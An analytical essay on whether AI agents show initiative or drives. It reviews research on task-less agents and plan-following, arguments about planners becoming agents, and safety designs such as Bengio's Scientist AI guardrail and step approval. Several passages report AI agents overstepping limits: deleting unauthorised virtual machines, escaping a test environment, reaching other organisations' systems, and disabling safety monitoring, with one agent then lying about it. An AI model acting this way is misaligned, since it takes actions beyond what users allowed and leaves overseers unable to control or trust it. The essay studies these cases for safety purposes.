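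Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "initiative", which Yudkowsky and Soares use for what harder tasks require. It can mean finding a way round a problem in an assigned task, or taking up a task that nobody assigned. An AI asked to cure Alzheimer's would need a great deal of the first kind, and the person asking presumably expects it to choose its own experiments. One of their main examples, an OpenAI model called o1 that got out of its test environment during a security exercise, also began with an assigned task. The model took a step that nobody had asked for, much like copying the key. An AI that finished its work on Alzheimer's and moved on to Parkinson's without being told to would be showing the second kind. Rewarding an AI for finishing what people ask for doesn't teach that directly. The AI would need a target of its own that lasted beyond the task, and Soares said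 he had the least argument for this part of the case.

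## What AI systems do without being asked

Soares and Christiano argued about wanting mostly by imagining future systems. Researchers have since tested what AI agents do with little or no instruction, and developers have reported agents that did more than anyone asked. People sometimes lump this evidence together, but it covers four different behaviours:

- An agent works out the right action and takes a different one. The parcel system writes that it should ring security, then rings the empty front desk again.
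- It acts without a task. Someone switches it on with no instructions, and it starts reading the mailroom's records.
- It does more than its task covers, such as copying the office key during a delivery.
- It pursues a goal that nobody gave it. For example, it decides that the office should stop using couriers and spends the week trying to bring this about.

### Working out the right action and taking another

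Imagine a row of buttons that pay out different random amounts, and a player who has fifty presses to earn as much as possible. A player who always presses the best button so far may never find a better one. A standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", gives each button a value that includes a bonus for uncertainty. In a common version,

$$\text{UCB}_i = \bar{r}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}},$$

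where $\bar{r}_i$ is the average payout of button $i$, $n_i$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The player presses the button with the highest value. An untried button always comes first, because its bonus is infinite.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Google's Gemma 2 27B model to write out this algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. Over 64 games, its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives the 58% figure as 64%. The model often calculated that it should try a new button but pressed a familiar one.

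The model pressed a button every time, so its problem differs from the inactivity of people with auto-activation deficit. When Schmied and colleagues had it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, so it seems to have had trouble exploring rather than acting on what it had found.

They also trained two smaller versions of Gemma 2 by rewarding them for their winnings. Both came closer to ideal play, and the smallest tried more of the buttons. Adding a reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. They conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. That is plausible, but they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones, so better exploration is only indirect evidence that training narrows the gap.

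Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for a similar gap inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move around a small text map with a key, a locked door and a goal. They used probes to read the model's position from its internal activity, and estimated from its moves how much it valued each position. The gap for a move $a$ is

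$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\left[g(s_{a'})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[g(s_a)\right],$$

where $s_a$ is the position the move leads to, $g$ is its estimated value, and the average is over the positions where the probes suggest the model might be. If the model makes the best use of that information, $R$ is zero.

Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. But when the model reasoned first, the probes' accuracy at finding its exact square fell from 35% to 13%. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

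The value estimates are a weak point. They predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, while random guessing among the four possible moves would predict 25%, so some of the measured gap could be error in $g$. Okcu and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on these estimates. They interrupted the reasoning, forced a choice, and found that the model's preferred move had usually settled about halfway through. When the model announced a decision, its preference had typically settled about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. Part of the written argument for a move may therefore come after the choice.

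### Using the abilities a model has

A model may also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare each model with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

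$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 14 cm on average, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. It builds 17 cm, so it scores 3/4. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

They estimated $R_{\text{full}}$ by testing each skill separately. In one task, a model could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before continuing.

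Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

One extra test measured something close to Soares's idea of persistence. The models had to build a 15-block tower. It fell partway through, and they could then start again or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models that rebuilt more also tended to score higher on the main measure.

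Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score might then reflect a competing goal rather than a weak one. They measured only how well models pursued goals given in the prompt. They also left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions. All eight models date from early 2025 or earlier.

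### Keeping to a plan

If planning and acting are separate, an agent can also depart from its own plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then do the task in an ordinary ReAct loop. A program checked whether they completed the steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. The share of runs that kept to the plan ranged from 12% for Gemma on software repairs to 68% for DeepSeek on one of the web tasks.

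On simulated household tasks, Gemma followed 92% of its plans with three steps or fewer, but only about 5% of those with six or seven. If it had deviated at the same rate on every step, it would have followed more than half of the longer plans. Longer plans may go with harder tasks, or give an agent more chances to find a shortcut.

Software that forced the agents to follow the type of plan they had chosen raised success on household tasks from 48% to 92%, and on software repairs from 36% to 44%. Part of the gain on household tasks may come from extra attempts, because the type of plan that worked best there involves carrying out several candidate plans and keeping the most promising result.

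Departing from a plan can also be sensible. *CivBench* (2026) tested agents on the strategy game *Civilization VI* and scored how many of their stated commitments they carried out within ten turns, with half credit for partial follow-through. Scores ranged from 48% to 66%. When an agent failed to found a second city as it had committed to do, the score couldn't distinguish forgetting from deciding that it had become a bad idea. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores a plan's quality separately from whether the agent follows it, because an agent can follow a bad plan perfectly.

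Trained habits are one likely cause of departures. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by programming agents. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines learned in training, which were often incomplete. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations. A poor plan did more harm than no plan, which suggests that the agents followed their instructions at least sometimes.

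In some newer tests, acting on the plan is no longer the main problem. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI scientists in simulated versions of real laboratories, reports 11 decisions that lost marks even though they were fully stated in the plan. The model carried out nine of them as planned, but lost marks on those when it read its own results or wrote its report.

### Agents with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from four companies without giving them a task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The agents could store notes in memory and send messages to a human operator, but they couldn't run code or act on anything else.

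All 18 runs produced organised activity, which Szeider sorted into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, studied how ants find food, invented a search algorithm based on "negative pheromones", wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by reading its own code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent, for example, predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the remaining seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects, and all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs were philosophy.

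The software started every cycle, even though the agents appear to start on their own. As soon as an agent finished a response, the loop ran it again with its last output as input. The prompt gave the agents no external task and let them do what they wanted, but it also included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that chose a project was therefore following instructions, although nobody had specified which project.

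The prompt probably influenced the subject matter too. It told the agents that they "exist in cycles" and that their responses were private notes to themselves, so they had a reason to write about what that is like. Szeider thinks the agents' training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for the patterns. The runs also used settings that make a model's output vary little, so it isn't surprising that some models did the same kind of thing in all three runs, but Grok 4 showed a different pattern in each.

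None of the agents asked for more abilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. This is mildly reassuring, but they had few ways to try either.

Other systems that seem to start by themselves also depend on instructions and triggers. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that worked overnight without a specific task. It started when the software detected that the user had been away for half an hour, and it chose jobs from built-in routines within preset limits. In this report's terms, it had a trigger and a standing request. *OpenLife* (2026) kept a group of agents running continuously and found that they mostly reacted to people and to each other, and started little themselves. But they were told in their default prompt that they had "no independent goals" and were encouraged to stay silent when idle. They may have been passive because they were following instructions, which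 could also explain why Szeider's agents were active.

The largest study of agents without a task found much less activity than Szeider did. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten models in folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals and a hospital's staffing tables. Each agent had up to 50 turns in which it could read files, write them, run simple programs or finish. In 1,800 runs, the prompt was "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do", or "You have no assigned task".

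The agents read the records in 97% of these runs but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 19%. In 80% of runs, the agent wrote no file and kept going until it ran out of turns or time. Kozachek and Srivastava label these runs "idle", although the agents were reading. The agents spent more than a quarter of all turns on files they had already read. In one run, Mistral Small opened the introductory file on its first turn and read it again on its fiftieth.

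The loop probably explains some of this. It required another action after every turn, and the agents could not wait or ask a person a question. In about a third of the runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. A model may reread a file just because it has to output an action and has nothing else to do.

In another 600 runs, the agents were asked for a short summary of the files. They wrote something in 86% of these runs but read the records in only half. The request led them to act, but often without the information they needed to do the job properly.

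The folders also never changed unless the agent changed them, so an agent that responds to a new email or a missed deadline would have looked passive here. Most of the ten models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their behaviour may be weak evidence of how the strongest agents behave.

### Doing more than the task asked

Users often complain that AI agents don't stay within their instructions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted failures that users had described and found that 13.0% involved breaking an explicit instruction. Another 11.5% involved departing from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved. People post about failures more than about uneventful tasks, so these figures don't measure how often agents misbehave.

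OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a case from a simulation of internal use. A user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, and some unsaved work may have been lost. It stopped when the user objected. The model persisted past an obstacle by changing the task into one it could complete. We would expect a system that pursues whatever the user currently requests to stop when told to, though one case is weak evidence.

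In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while working on a repair. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. The other agent was moving a program to a new system. It removed the monitoring so that the program would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

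The first agent ran on the model GPT-6.1 Sol, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails, and then lied about it* (2026). Both cases happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI didn't consider them its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. Over-persistence would mean that the agents were trying to finish their work and read their instructions too broadly. This fits the first case quite well, since an agent that ignored the reason for an instruction not to send messages could take it to cover alerts. It also fits the removal of the monitoring, because the reference version had no monitoring.

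The false statement is harder to explain this way. The agent may have been hiding what it did, or it may have described its work without checking, as language models often do. ABC News doesn't report enough to tell which. We also can't infer that the agents wanted to escape monitoring just because they disabled it. Agents may often remove parts that are missing from a reference version, and a company is more likely to notice and report the removal of a safety monitor than of something unimportant.

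Testers could help separate these explanations by giving an agent many programs to move, some with an extra monitoring component and others with an equally dispensable component unrelated to safety. If the agent removed both kinds equally often, over-persistence would be a good explanation. If it removed monitoring components more often, that would be evidence that it treated monitoring as something to get rid of. OpenAI says it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

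The October cases weren't the first. In July, OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that persistence lets long-running models solve hard problems but also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, one such model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes models that acted against the goals of their assigned tasks during a security evaluation and gained access to other organisations' systems.

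The commentator thezvi guessed in August that OpenAI was relying more heavily on reinforcement learning for long tasks, and that this was causing more misbehaviour. This fits the copied key calculation, in which training reinforces an extra step that makes success more likely. But reports could also increase because of closer monitoring or greater use of agents, and nobody outside the company has the figures to separate these causes.

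### Goals that nobody supplied

In all of these incidents, someone had given the agent a task. The best recent evidence about goals that didn't come from a prompt is from the public-service folders. Kozachek and Srivastava had put unresolved problems in the records, such as reviews awaiting a decision, gaps in the data and districts receiving less than their share. These are like the parcel that the mailroom's records show as undelivered but no one mentions.

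Nine of the ten models mentioned at least one such problem in 72% of their open-ended runs but worked on one in only 4%. When the prompt was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", they mentioned a problem in 59% of runs and worked on one in 3%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran only with the second prompt and in a small repeat study, behaved very differently from the other models. With the second prompt, it worked on a problem in 87% of its runs. In 35% of those runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records, which no other model did. It also wrote that it needed an instruction in 97% of the runs, so it must often have gone ahead without one.

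We can't be very confident that this counts as acting unasked, because someone who says "see what needs doing" might want either a list or the work done. But the result is a reason not to assume that newer models would be as passive as the other nine.

Kozachek and Srivastava tested whether wording matters by rewriting two of the prompts in two ways each. For example, "You have no assigned task" became "There is currently no task for you to complete". They tried the new versions on two small models in all four sets of records, for 320 runs in total.

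Each model produced the same kind of output across these changes, but how often it acted varied. Whenever Llama 3.1 8B wrote files, they were empty or generic, and the few files that Qwen 2.5 7B wrote agreed with the records. The share of runs in which Llama produced something ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the wording and the records. With the education records, Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in no runs with one rewording, and in every run with another. In an emptier test folder, one model probed the limits of its environment about three times a run with the original prompt and almost never with a reworded one.

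A headline like "AI agents probe their limits when left alone" could therefore depend on a single sentence in the prompt. The general finding that small models mostly read and rarely do useful work is more robust, but nobody has repeated the rewording test on the strongest models.

Choosing a goal is also different from continuing to pursue it. The o3 agent that studied ants worked on its algorithm for most of its ten cycles, but it had its stored notes and previous output to remind it. If GPT-5 had a lasting goal of its own, we might expect separate runs to return to it. Szeider's GPT-5 agents all set themselves projects, but one designed artefacts and another built a system for organising knowledge.

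### What the evidence can show about drives

A drive has to both start a pursuit and sustain it, and each kind of evidence bears on only part of that.

| Behaviour | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the right action and taking another | Correct reasoning doesn't guarantee the matching action | That the system has no drive, since people with strong desires also act against their own judgement |
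| Acting without a task | What a model tends to do once software is running it | That it would have started by itself |
| Doing more than the task asked | That a request doesn't reliably limit what an agent does | That the extra steps served an end of the agent's own |
| Choosing a goal that nobody supplied | That a model can fill in a target when the prompt leaves one out | That the target would last after someone withdrew it |

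A language model always needs software to start it, so the more useful test is whether it keeps a goal after a request ends. Researchers could let an agent choose a project, delete its notes, and see whether it returned to the same project in a new run. They could also change or withdraw its task partway through while leaving the old files accessible. Neither Szeider nor Kozachek and Srivastava ran these tests, so their agents' projects could be anything from lasting goals to the most likely continuation of a prompt that asked them to find something to do.

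## How planners come to be given the means to act

The agents in those tests already had an execution loop before the tests began. A system that only prints plans can acquire one without having any drive. A reader may build the loop because the plan includes that step, or a developer may add it because customers want parcels delivered rather than instructions for delivering them.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

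In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool AI could find is to turn it into an agent with that goal. In outline:

1. Someone asks a tool for the best realistic plan, using only the resources they control.
2. The best plan uses those resources as effectively as possible.
3. One of those resources is the tool, which may be better at the job than anything else they have.
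4. So the best plan is to let the tool do the job.

The parcel planner might print a single step: "Connect this program to the phone and the courier account." Armstrong notes that the plan could be less direct. It could involve copying the software into an agent's design, or turn the tool into an agent as a side effect of something complicated. People could also come to consult the tool so often and follow it so faithfully that they and the tool together work as an agent.

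The third premise leaves out the effort of connecting the planner. Suppose connecting it raises the chance of each delivery from 60% to 90%, but takes as much effort as five successful deliveries are worth. Connecting it is then worthwhile only if there are at least seventeen parcels to deliver. "Almost any goal" is therefore too strong, although the effort would hardly matter for a project like curing a disease.

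The planner also has to count itself among the available resources. One commenter thought the crucial ability was thinking about changes to its own design. Another gave an example of how the same ability can produce another odd plan. He imagined asking a machine with two modules to solve a problem as cheaply as possible. The machine sells the module it doesn't need today, though its owner may need it tomorrow.

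A third commenter objected that a tool told to "do X and stop" wouldn't create an agent to pursue X, because the agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. That is true, but the objection still holds if the request covers what happens afterwards. If someone wants a million paperclips and nothing more, a plan that leaves behind an agent that keeps making paperclips is a bad plan, but it is hard to write "nothing more" into the rule that scores plans.

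Other commenters pointed out that hammers, compilers and repair manuals never become agents, but this is weak evidence about planners because these tools don't search for plans. Google Maps is a better example because it does plan, but it can only output routes.

Armstrong's claim that a tool would be "motivated" to get people to make it an agent goes further than his premises. A planner may print the suggestion that people make it an agent, but the reader's agreement won't raise its score unless its scoring rule counts readers' reactions. Armstrong partly allows for this by saying that concealment would depend on how people had programmed the tool's preferences.

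### A program that somebody has to run

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story by the LessWrong member Veedrac, starts with a language model that predicts text, which is even less like an agent than Armstrong's tool. The model has no memory between runs, is capable of only about ten seconds' worth of coherent thought, and has no information about the computer it runs on.

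A user asks a model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

Nothing in the story suggests the model is trying to become an agent. The user asked for an effective way to get paperclips, and a program that tries many ideas at once is one. The user reads the program, realises it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders, and doesn't run it.

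Veedrac then describes what else might have happened. The program might have crashed or bought too many paperclips. Or one call to the model might have written code to coordinate the other calls, and a later call might have added a shared database, until a swarm of programs was pursuing paperclips far more skilfully than any single call could.

That ending needs four things to be true:

1. The model can find answers much better than the obvious ones.
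2. It knows that a program can call a model like itself.
3. Somebody runs the program on a computer with the necessary access.
4. The resulting code works often enough to keep going and to improve.

The fourth premise is easy to underestimate, because a modest improvement in the model's coding could determine whether the swarm dies out or grows. Suppose each working program starts two more on average. If 40% of the new ones work, each round has only 0.8 times as many working programs as the last, and the swarm soon dies out. If 60% work, each round has 1.2 times as many, and one program becomes about 38 after twenty rounds.

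The third premise fails in the story. The model also had to invent the command for calling itself, so the user would presumably have had to correct that command before the program did anything. Veedrac accepts that the user would find it harder not to run the code if an intelligent agent were trying to get them to. Rohin Shah's point about written plans also applies here, because the program was short enough for the user to see where it might lead.

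One commenter doubted that readers would be so careful. If such a model existed, the commenter wrote, somebody would build a tool that ran its code at the press of a button. Programmers were already connecting GPT-3 to their command lines. Such tools now exist. Coding agents run commands that their models write, and users can let them do so without reading each one.

Another commenter objected to the picture of a finished plan with agency added at the end, because people also think while they carry out plans. They thought the one-line difference between an oracle and an agent held only in an idealised limit, and was confusing when applied to realistic systems. Veedrac replied that the story's model produces its steps on demand, so it keeps supplying ideas while the program runs. That answers the objection for the story, but it also means that the program needs the model throughout, so cutting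 off access to the model stops the swarm.

Veedrac takes a broader view, expressed in the title, that the danger lies in how good the answers are and that agents are just the most convenient way to act on them. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling a different model. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, it helps invent self-copying machines. A commenter replied that many highly optimised answers are harmless, such as the length of a piece of wood measured to the nearest atom. Veedrac agreed that this answer is safe, but said the reason is that a measurement leaves so little room for anything else.

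### Why developers add the loop

In the discussion of Armstrong's argument, someone asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". The parcel planner could change in this way. At first it prints phone numbers. A developer adds a button that dials them, then a box marked "Don't ask again", then a timer that checks for new parcels. Each change saves a few clicks, and the last one produces the continuous wrapper.

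Gwern makes two separate claims about why this will keep happening. One is economic: systems that act are worth more than systems that advise. People don't want excellent directions, he writes, they want to be at their destination without driving. A person who has to approve or carry out each decision also limits how fast the whole process can go. If the person accounts for a share $h$ of the total time, then no improvement to the AI can speed the process up by more than

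$$\frac{1}{h}.$$

In Gwern's example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, the system can become at most twice as fast while that person remains part of it. The person's fraction of the delay also grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes five minutes to plan a delivery and a person takes five more to check the plan. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes five and a half minutes and the person accounts for 91% of it, so replacing the person would save nearly all the time instead of half.

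The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Human judgement used to improve the play a great deal, but Gwern says that from around 2007 players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Developers have done what Gwern predicted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reported that by early 2025 the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on building agents that could handle almost any task a person can. In January 2026, Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs was "irresistible". His statement is an informed critic's judgement, not a measurement, but OpenAI's reports of agents changing its internal software show that at least one developer also relies on agents for its own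 work.

It's less clear that systems that only advise will disappear. Many people still use AI mainly to answer questions. Gwern himself says that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, though he expects the pressure to remain.

### Whether acting makes a system better at learning

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, and he offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can always match a tool, and it can beat the tool whenever some other action would help.

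This closely resembles the proof by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues about online agents and offline planners, yet the models they tested did worse as agents. More options help only a system that uses them well. Gwern's proof accordingly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Newer models may come closer to meeting this condition.

He has a better argument from the choice of data. Suppose the parcel planner can make 40 trial bookings to compare two couriers. One courier's delivery times typically vary by 10 minutes and the other's by 30. With 20 bookings each, the variance of the estimated difference is

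$$\frac{10^2}{20} + \frac{30^2}{20} = 50.$$

With 10 bookings for the steady courier and 30 for the erratic one, it falls to

$$\frac{10^2}{10} + \frac{30^2}{30} = 40.$$

A planner that notices the difference early and shifts its bookings learns more from the same number of parcels. Gwern cites cases where choosing data this way improves on an even split by 50% or more.

But the planner can print "try the erratic courier next" and wait for someone to make the booking and report the result. Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that science doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning, because probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments. Waiting for a person takes time, so part of Gwern's claim about learning reduces to his economic claim.

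Recent practice supports the learning claim in a narrower form. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from what earns a reward. Much of this training uses mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. People can then use the trained models in a chat window without tools. The models that matched the best conventional planners in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues had no tools either. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of learning by acting without giving the finished system tools. The training may still have taught the system to persist, which would matter if someone gave it tools later.

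### Good planners waiting for an agent

A planner that never acts can still make later agents more capable. Some people call this a planning overhang, by analogy with a "hardware overhang", in which powerful computers already exist when someone writes a program that can use them.

Suppose an office has an agent that can phone people and book couriers but plans badly. If someone lets it consult an excellent plan-only system, it starts acting on excellent plans the same day. Otherwise, people might have had years to learn from the mistakes of agents that planned badly, while those mistakes were small.

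By the same argument, improving a planner from slightly below human level to human level doesn't help people much, because they can already plan that well. But it could greatly help an agent that had no other way to plan at that level. On this reasoning, even safety research that makes a plan-only system more reliable could make a future agent more dangerous. One proposed response is to build agents sooner and slow down work on planners, so that the first influential agents are weak.

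Holding planners back would keep people from using good ones to prepare for agents. It also assumes that dangerous agents will come anyway. The gap between planners and agents is small at present, because developers usually use the same language model for both. It would widen if laws or caution kept agents off the market for years while planners went on improving. The overhang is therefore a drawback of leaving the loop out, and it gets worse the longer people wait before adding the loop.

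### Designs that leave something out

Eric Drexler proposes building many systems with limited jobs instead of one agent with a general goal, an approach he calls comprehensive AI services. One service might estimate traffic, another draft delivery plans, and a third book a courier when asked and then stop. Each gets a task, a budget and a deadline. Other services help develop new ones, so the collection can become very capable without any part pursuing an open-ended aim.

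Some of Drexler's services act, so his proposal includes the execution loop but leaves out a lasting general goal. Its weak point is the handoff of results from one service to the next. If people carry the results, they slow everything down, and somebody will want to replace them with software. If that software ran on a timer and had a saved goal, it would turn the collection of services into something like the continuous parcel system.

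Bengio and colleagues leave out more from their Scientist AI, which has a world model that generates theories to explain data and a separate part that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They foresee it helping scientists, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping to design more intelligent AI safely.

An ordinary language model learns partly by imitating people, so it can pick up their goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes how the Scientist AI would avoid this. Before training, software rewrites most text as a record of who said what. For example, "The porter is on duty" becomes "the front desk said that the porter is on duty". The system then has to estimate whether the porter is on duty, as one possible explanation of why the desk said so. If someone in the training text begs not to be switched off, the system treats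 this as a fact about that person to be explained, rather than as speech to imitate.

Training never rewards the system for what its answers cause. It could still become dangerous by accident, so the paper tries to bound the chance of this. Imagine sorting all the predictors that training could start from into bands, according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then at every stage of training,

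$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R.$$

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

The inequality is simple algebra, as the paper acknowledges, and the hard part is showing that $C$ and $R$ are small. The argument is that $R$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, all hiding the same danger, and that $C$ is small because training contains no signal that points towards such errors. Both claims are plausible, but $C$ and $R$ would be very hard to measure. $R$ depends partly on what share of good predictors are dangerous, and nobody could find those good predictors by random sampling, because a network with random settings almost never predicts well.

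LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) presents the result as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The paper sets requirements for the software that rewrites the training text, but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero says it is now working on such agents.

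### When questions about actions become choices

Someone could ask the Scientist AI 15,625 questions about the parcel, one for each possible sequence: "If these six things happen in this order, will the parcel be in the office by noon?" The predictor gives a probability for each, and a few lines of code then select the sequence with the highest probability. Together, the predictor and the code are a planner, although the predictor itself chooses nothing. Adding a line of code to carry out the selected sequence would make them an agent.

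The paper states that its guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor in this way. It proposes keeping all the choosing in the outer code, where people can read it. This is an advantage over a trained network, in which predicting and choosing may be hard to separate. LawZero similarly separates a generator, which proposes ideas, from a neutral estimator, which evaluates them.

The outer code also includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it asks the predictor how likely some specified harm $H$ is if the answer goes out, and how likely if it doesn't. It compares the two using log-odds, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

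$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,P(H \mid \text{release}) - \text{logit}\,P(H \mid \text{withhold}).$$

If $\Delta$ reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. Suppose printing the parcel plan would raise the chance of a burglary from 1% to 3%. Then $\Delta$ is about 1.12, and a threshold of 0.5 would block the plan. A rise from one in a million to three in a million gives almost the same figure, 1.10, so the guardrail is also sensitive to rare disasters.

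But small increases can add up. If a thousand answers each raised the log-odds by 0.01, every one would pass. Together they could raise the log-odds by 10, which turns a chance of one in ten thousand into about 69%. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for the whole period of use, but it has to assume that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay within that limit. It also assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice. That is usually true of advice, but an agent halfway through a job may do harm by stopping.

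Critics of the original proposal thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems, and doubted that its safeguards would hold for superhuman systems. The later paper partly answers the first criticism by placing the choice in the outer code. Developers may well be able to build a predictor whose answers aren't selected for their effects, but those answers will still be useful for selecting actions, which is much of the reason for asking.

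### What it costs to approve each step

Developers can also keep the loop but make it wait for a person to approve each step. Suppose a job has 40 steps, and the AI needs 5 seconds for each one and the person needs 25 seconds to review it. The job then takes 20 minutes instead of 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Even if the AI worked instantly, the job would still take 16 minutes and 40 seconds.

If the person approves only the four steps that spend money or can't be undone, the job takes five minutes. The saving depends on software recognising those steps correctly. Deleting a virtual machine is easy to recognise, and an approval request that named the machines would have given the user in OpenAI's report a chance to notice they were the wrong three.

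These figures apply only if the person is at the screen. If they are in a meeting until noon, the parcel will be late no matter how quickly they read.

Approval also becomes less useful as people grow used to giving it. Gwern notes that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, and that drivers who follow satellite navigation lose some of the skill they would need to correct it. A reviewer who spots 95% of harmful steps when reading carefully, but reads only half of all steps and approves the rest unread, would catch fewer than half of the harmful ones. The system would still stop and wait 40 times.

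An automatic guardrail could approve routine steps and send only doubtful cases to a person, who would then have time to read them. But the person would never see a harmful step that the guardrail misclassified as safe.
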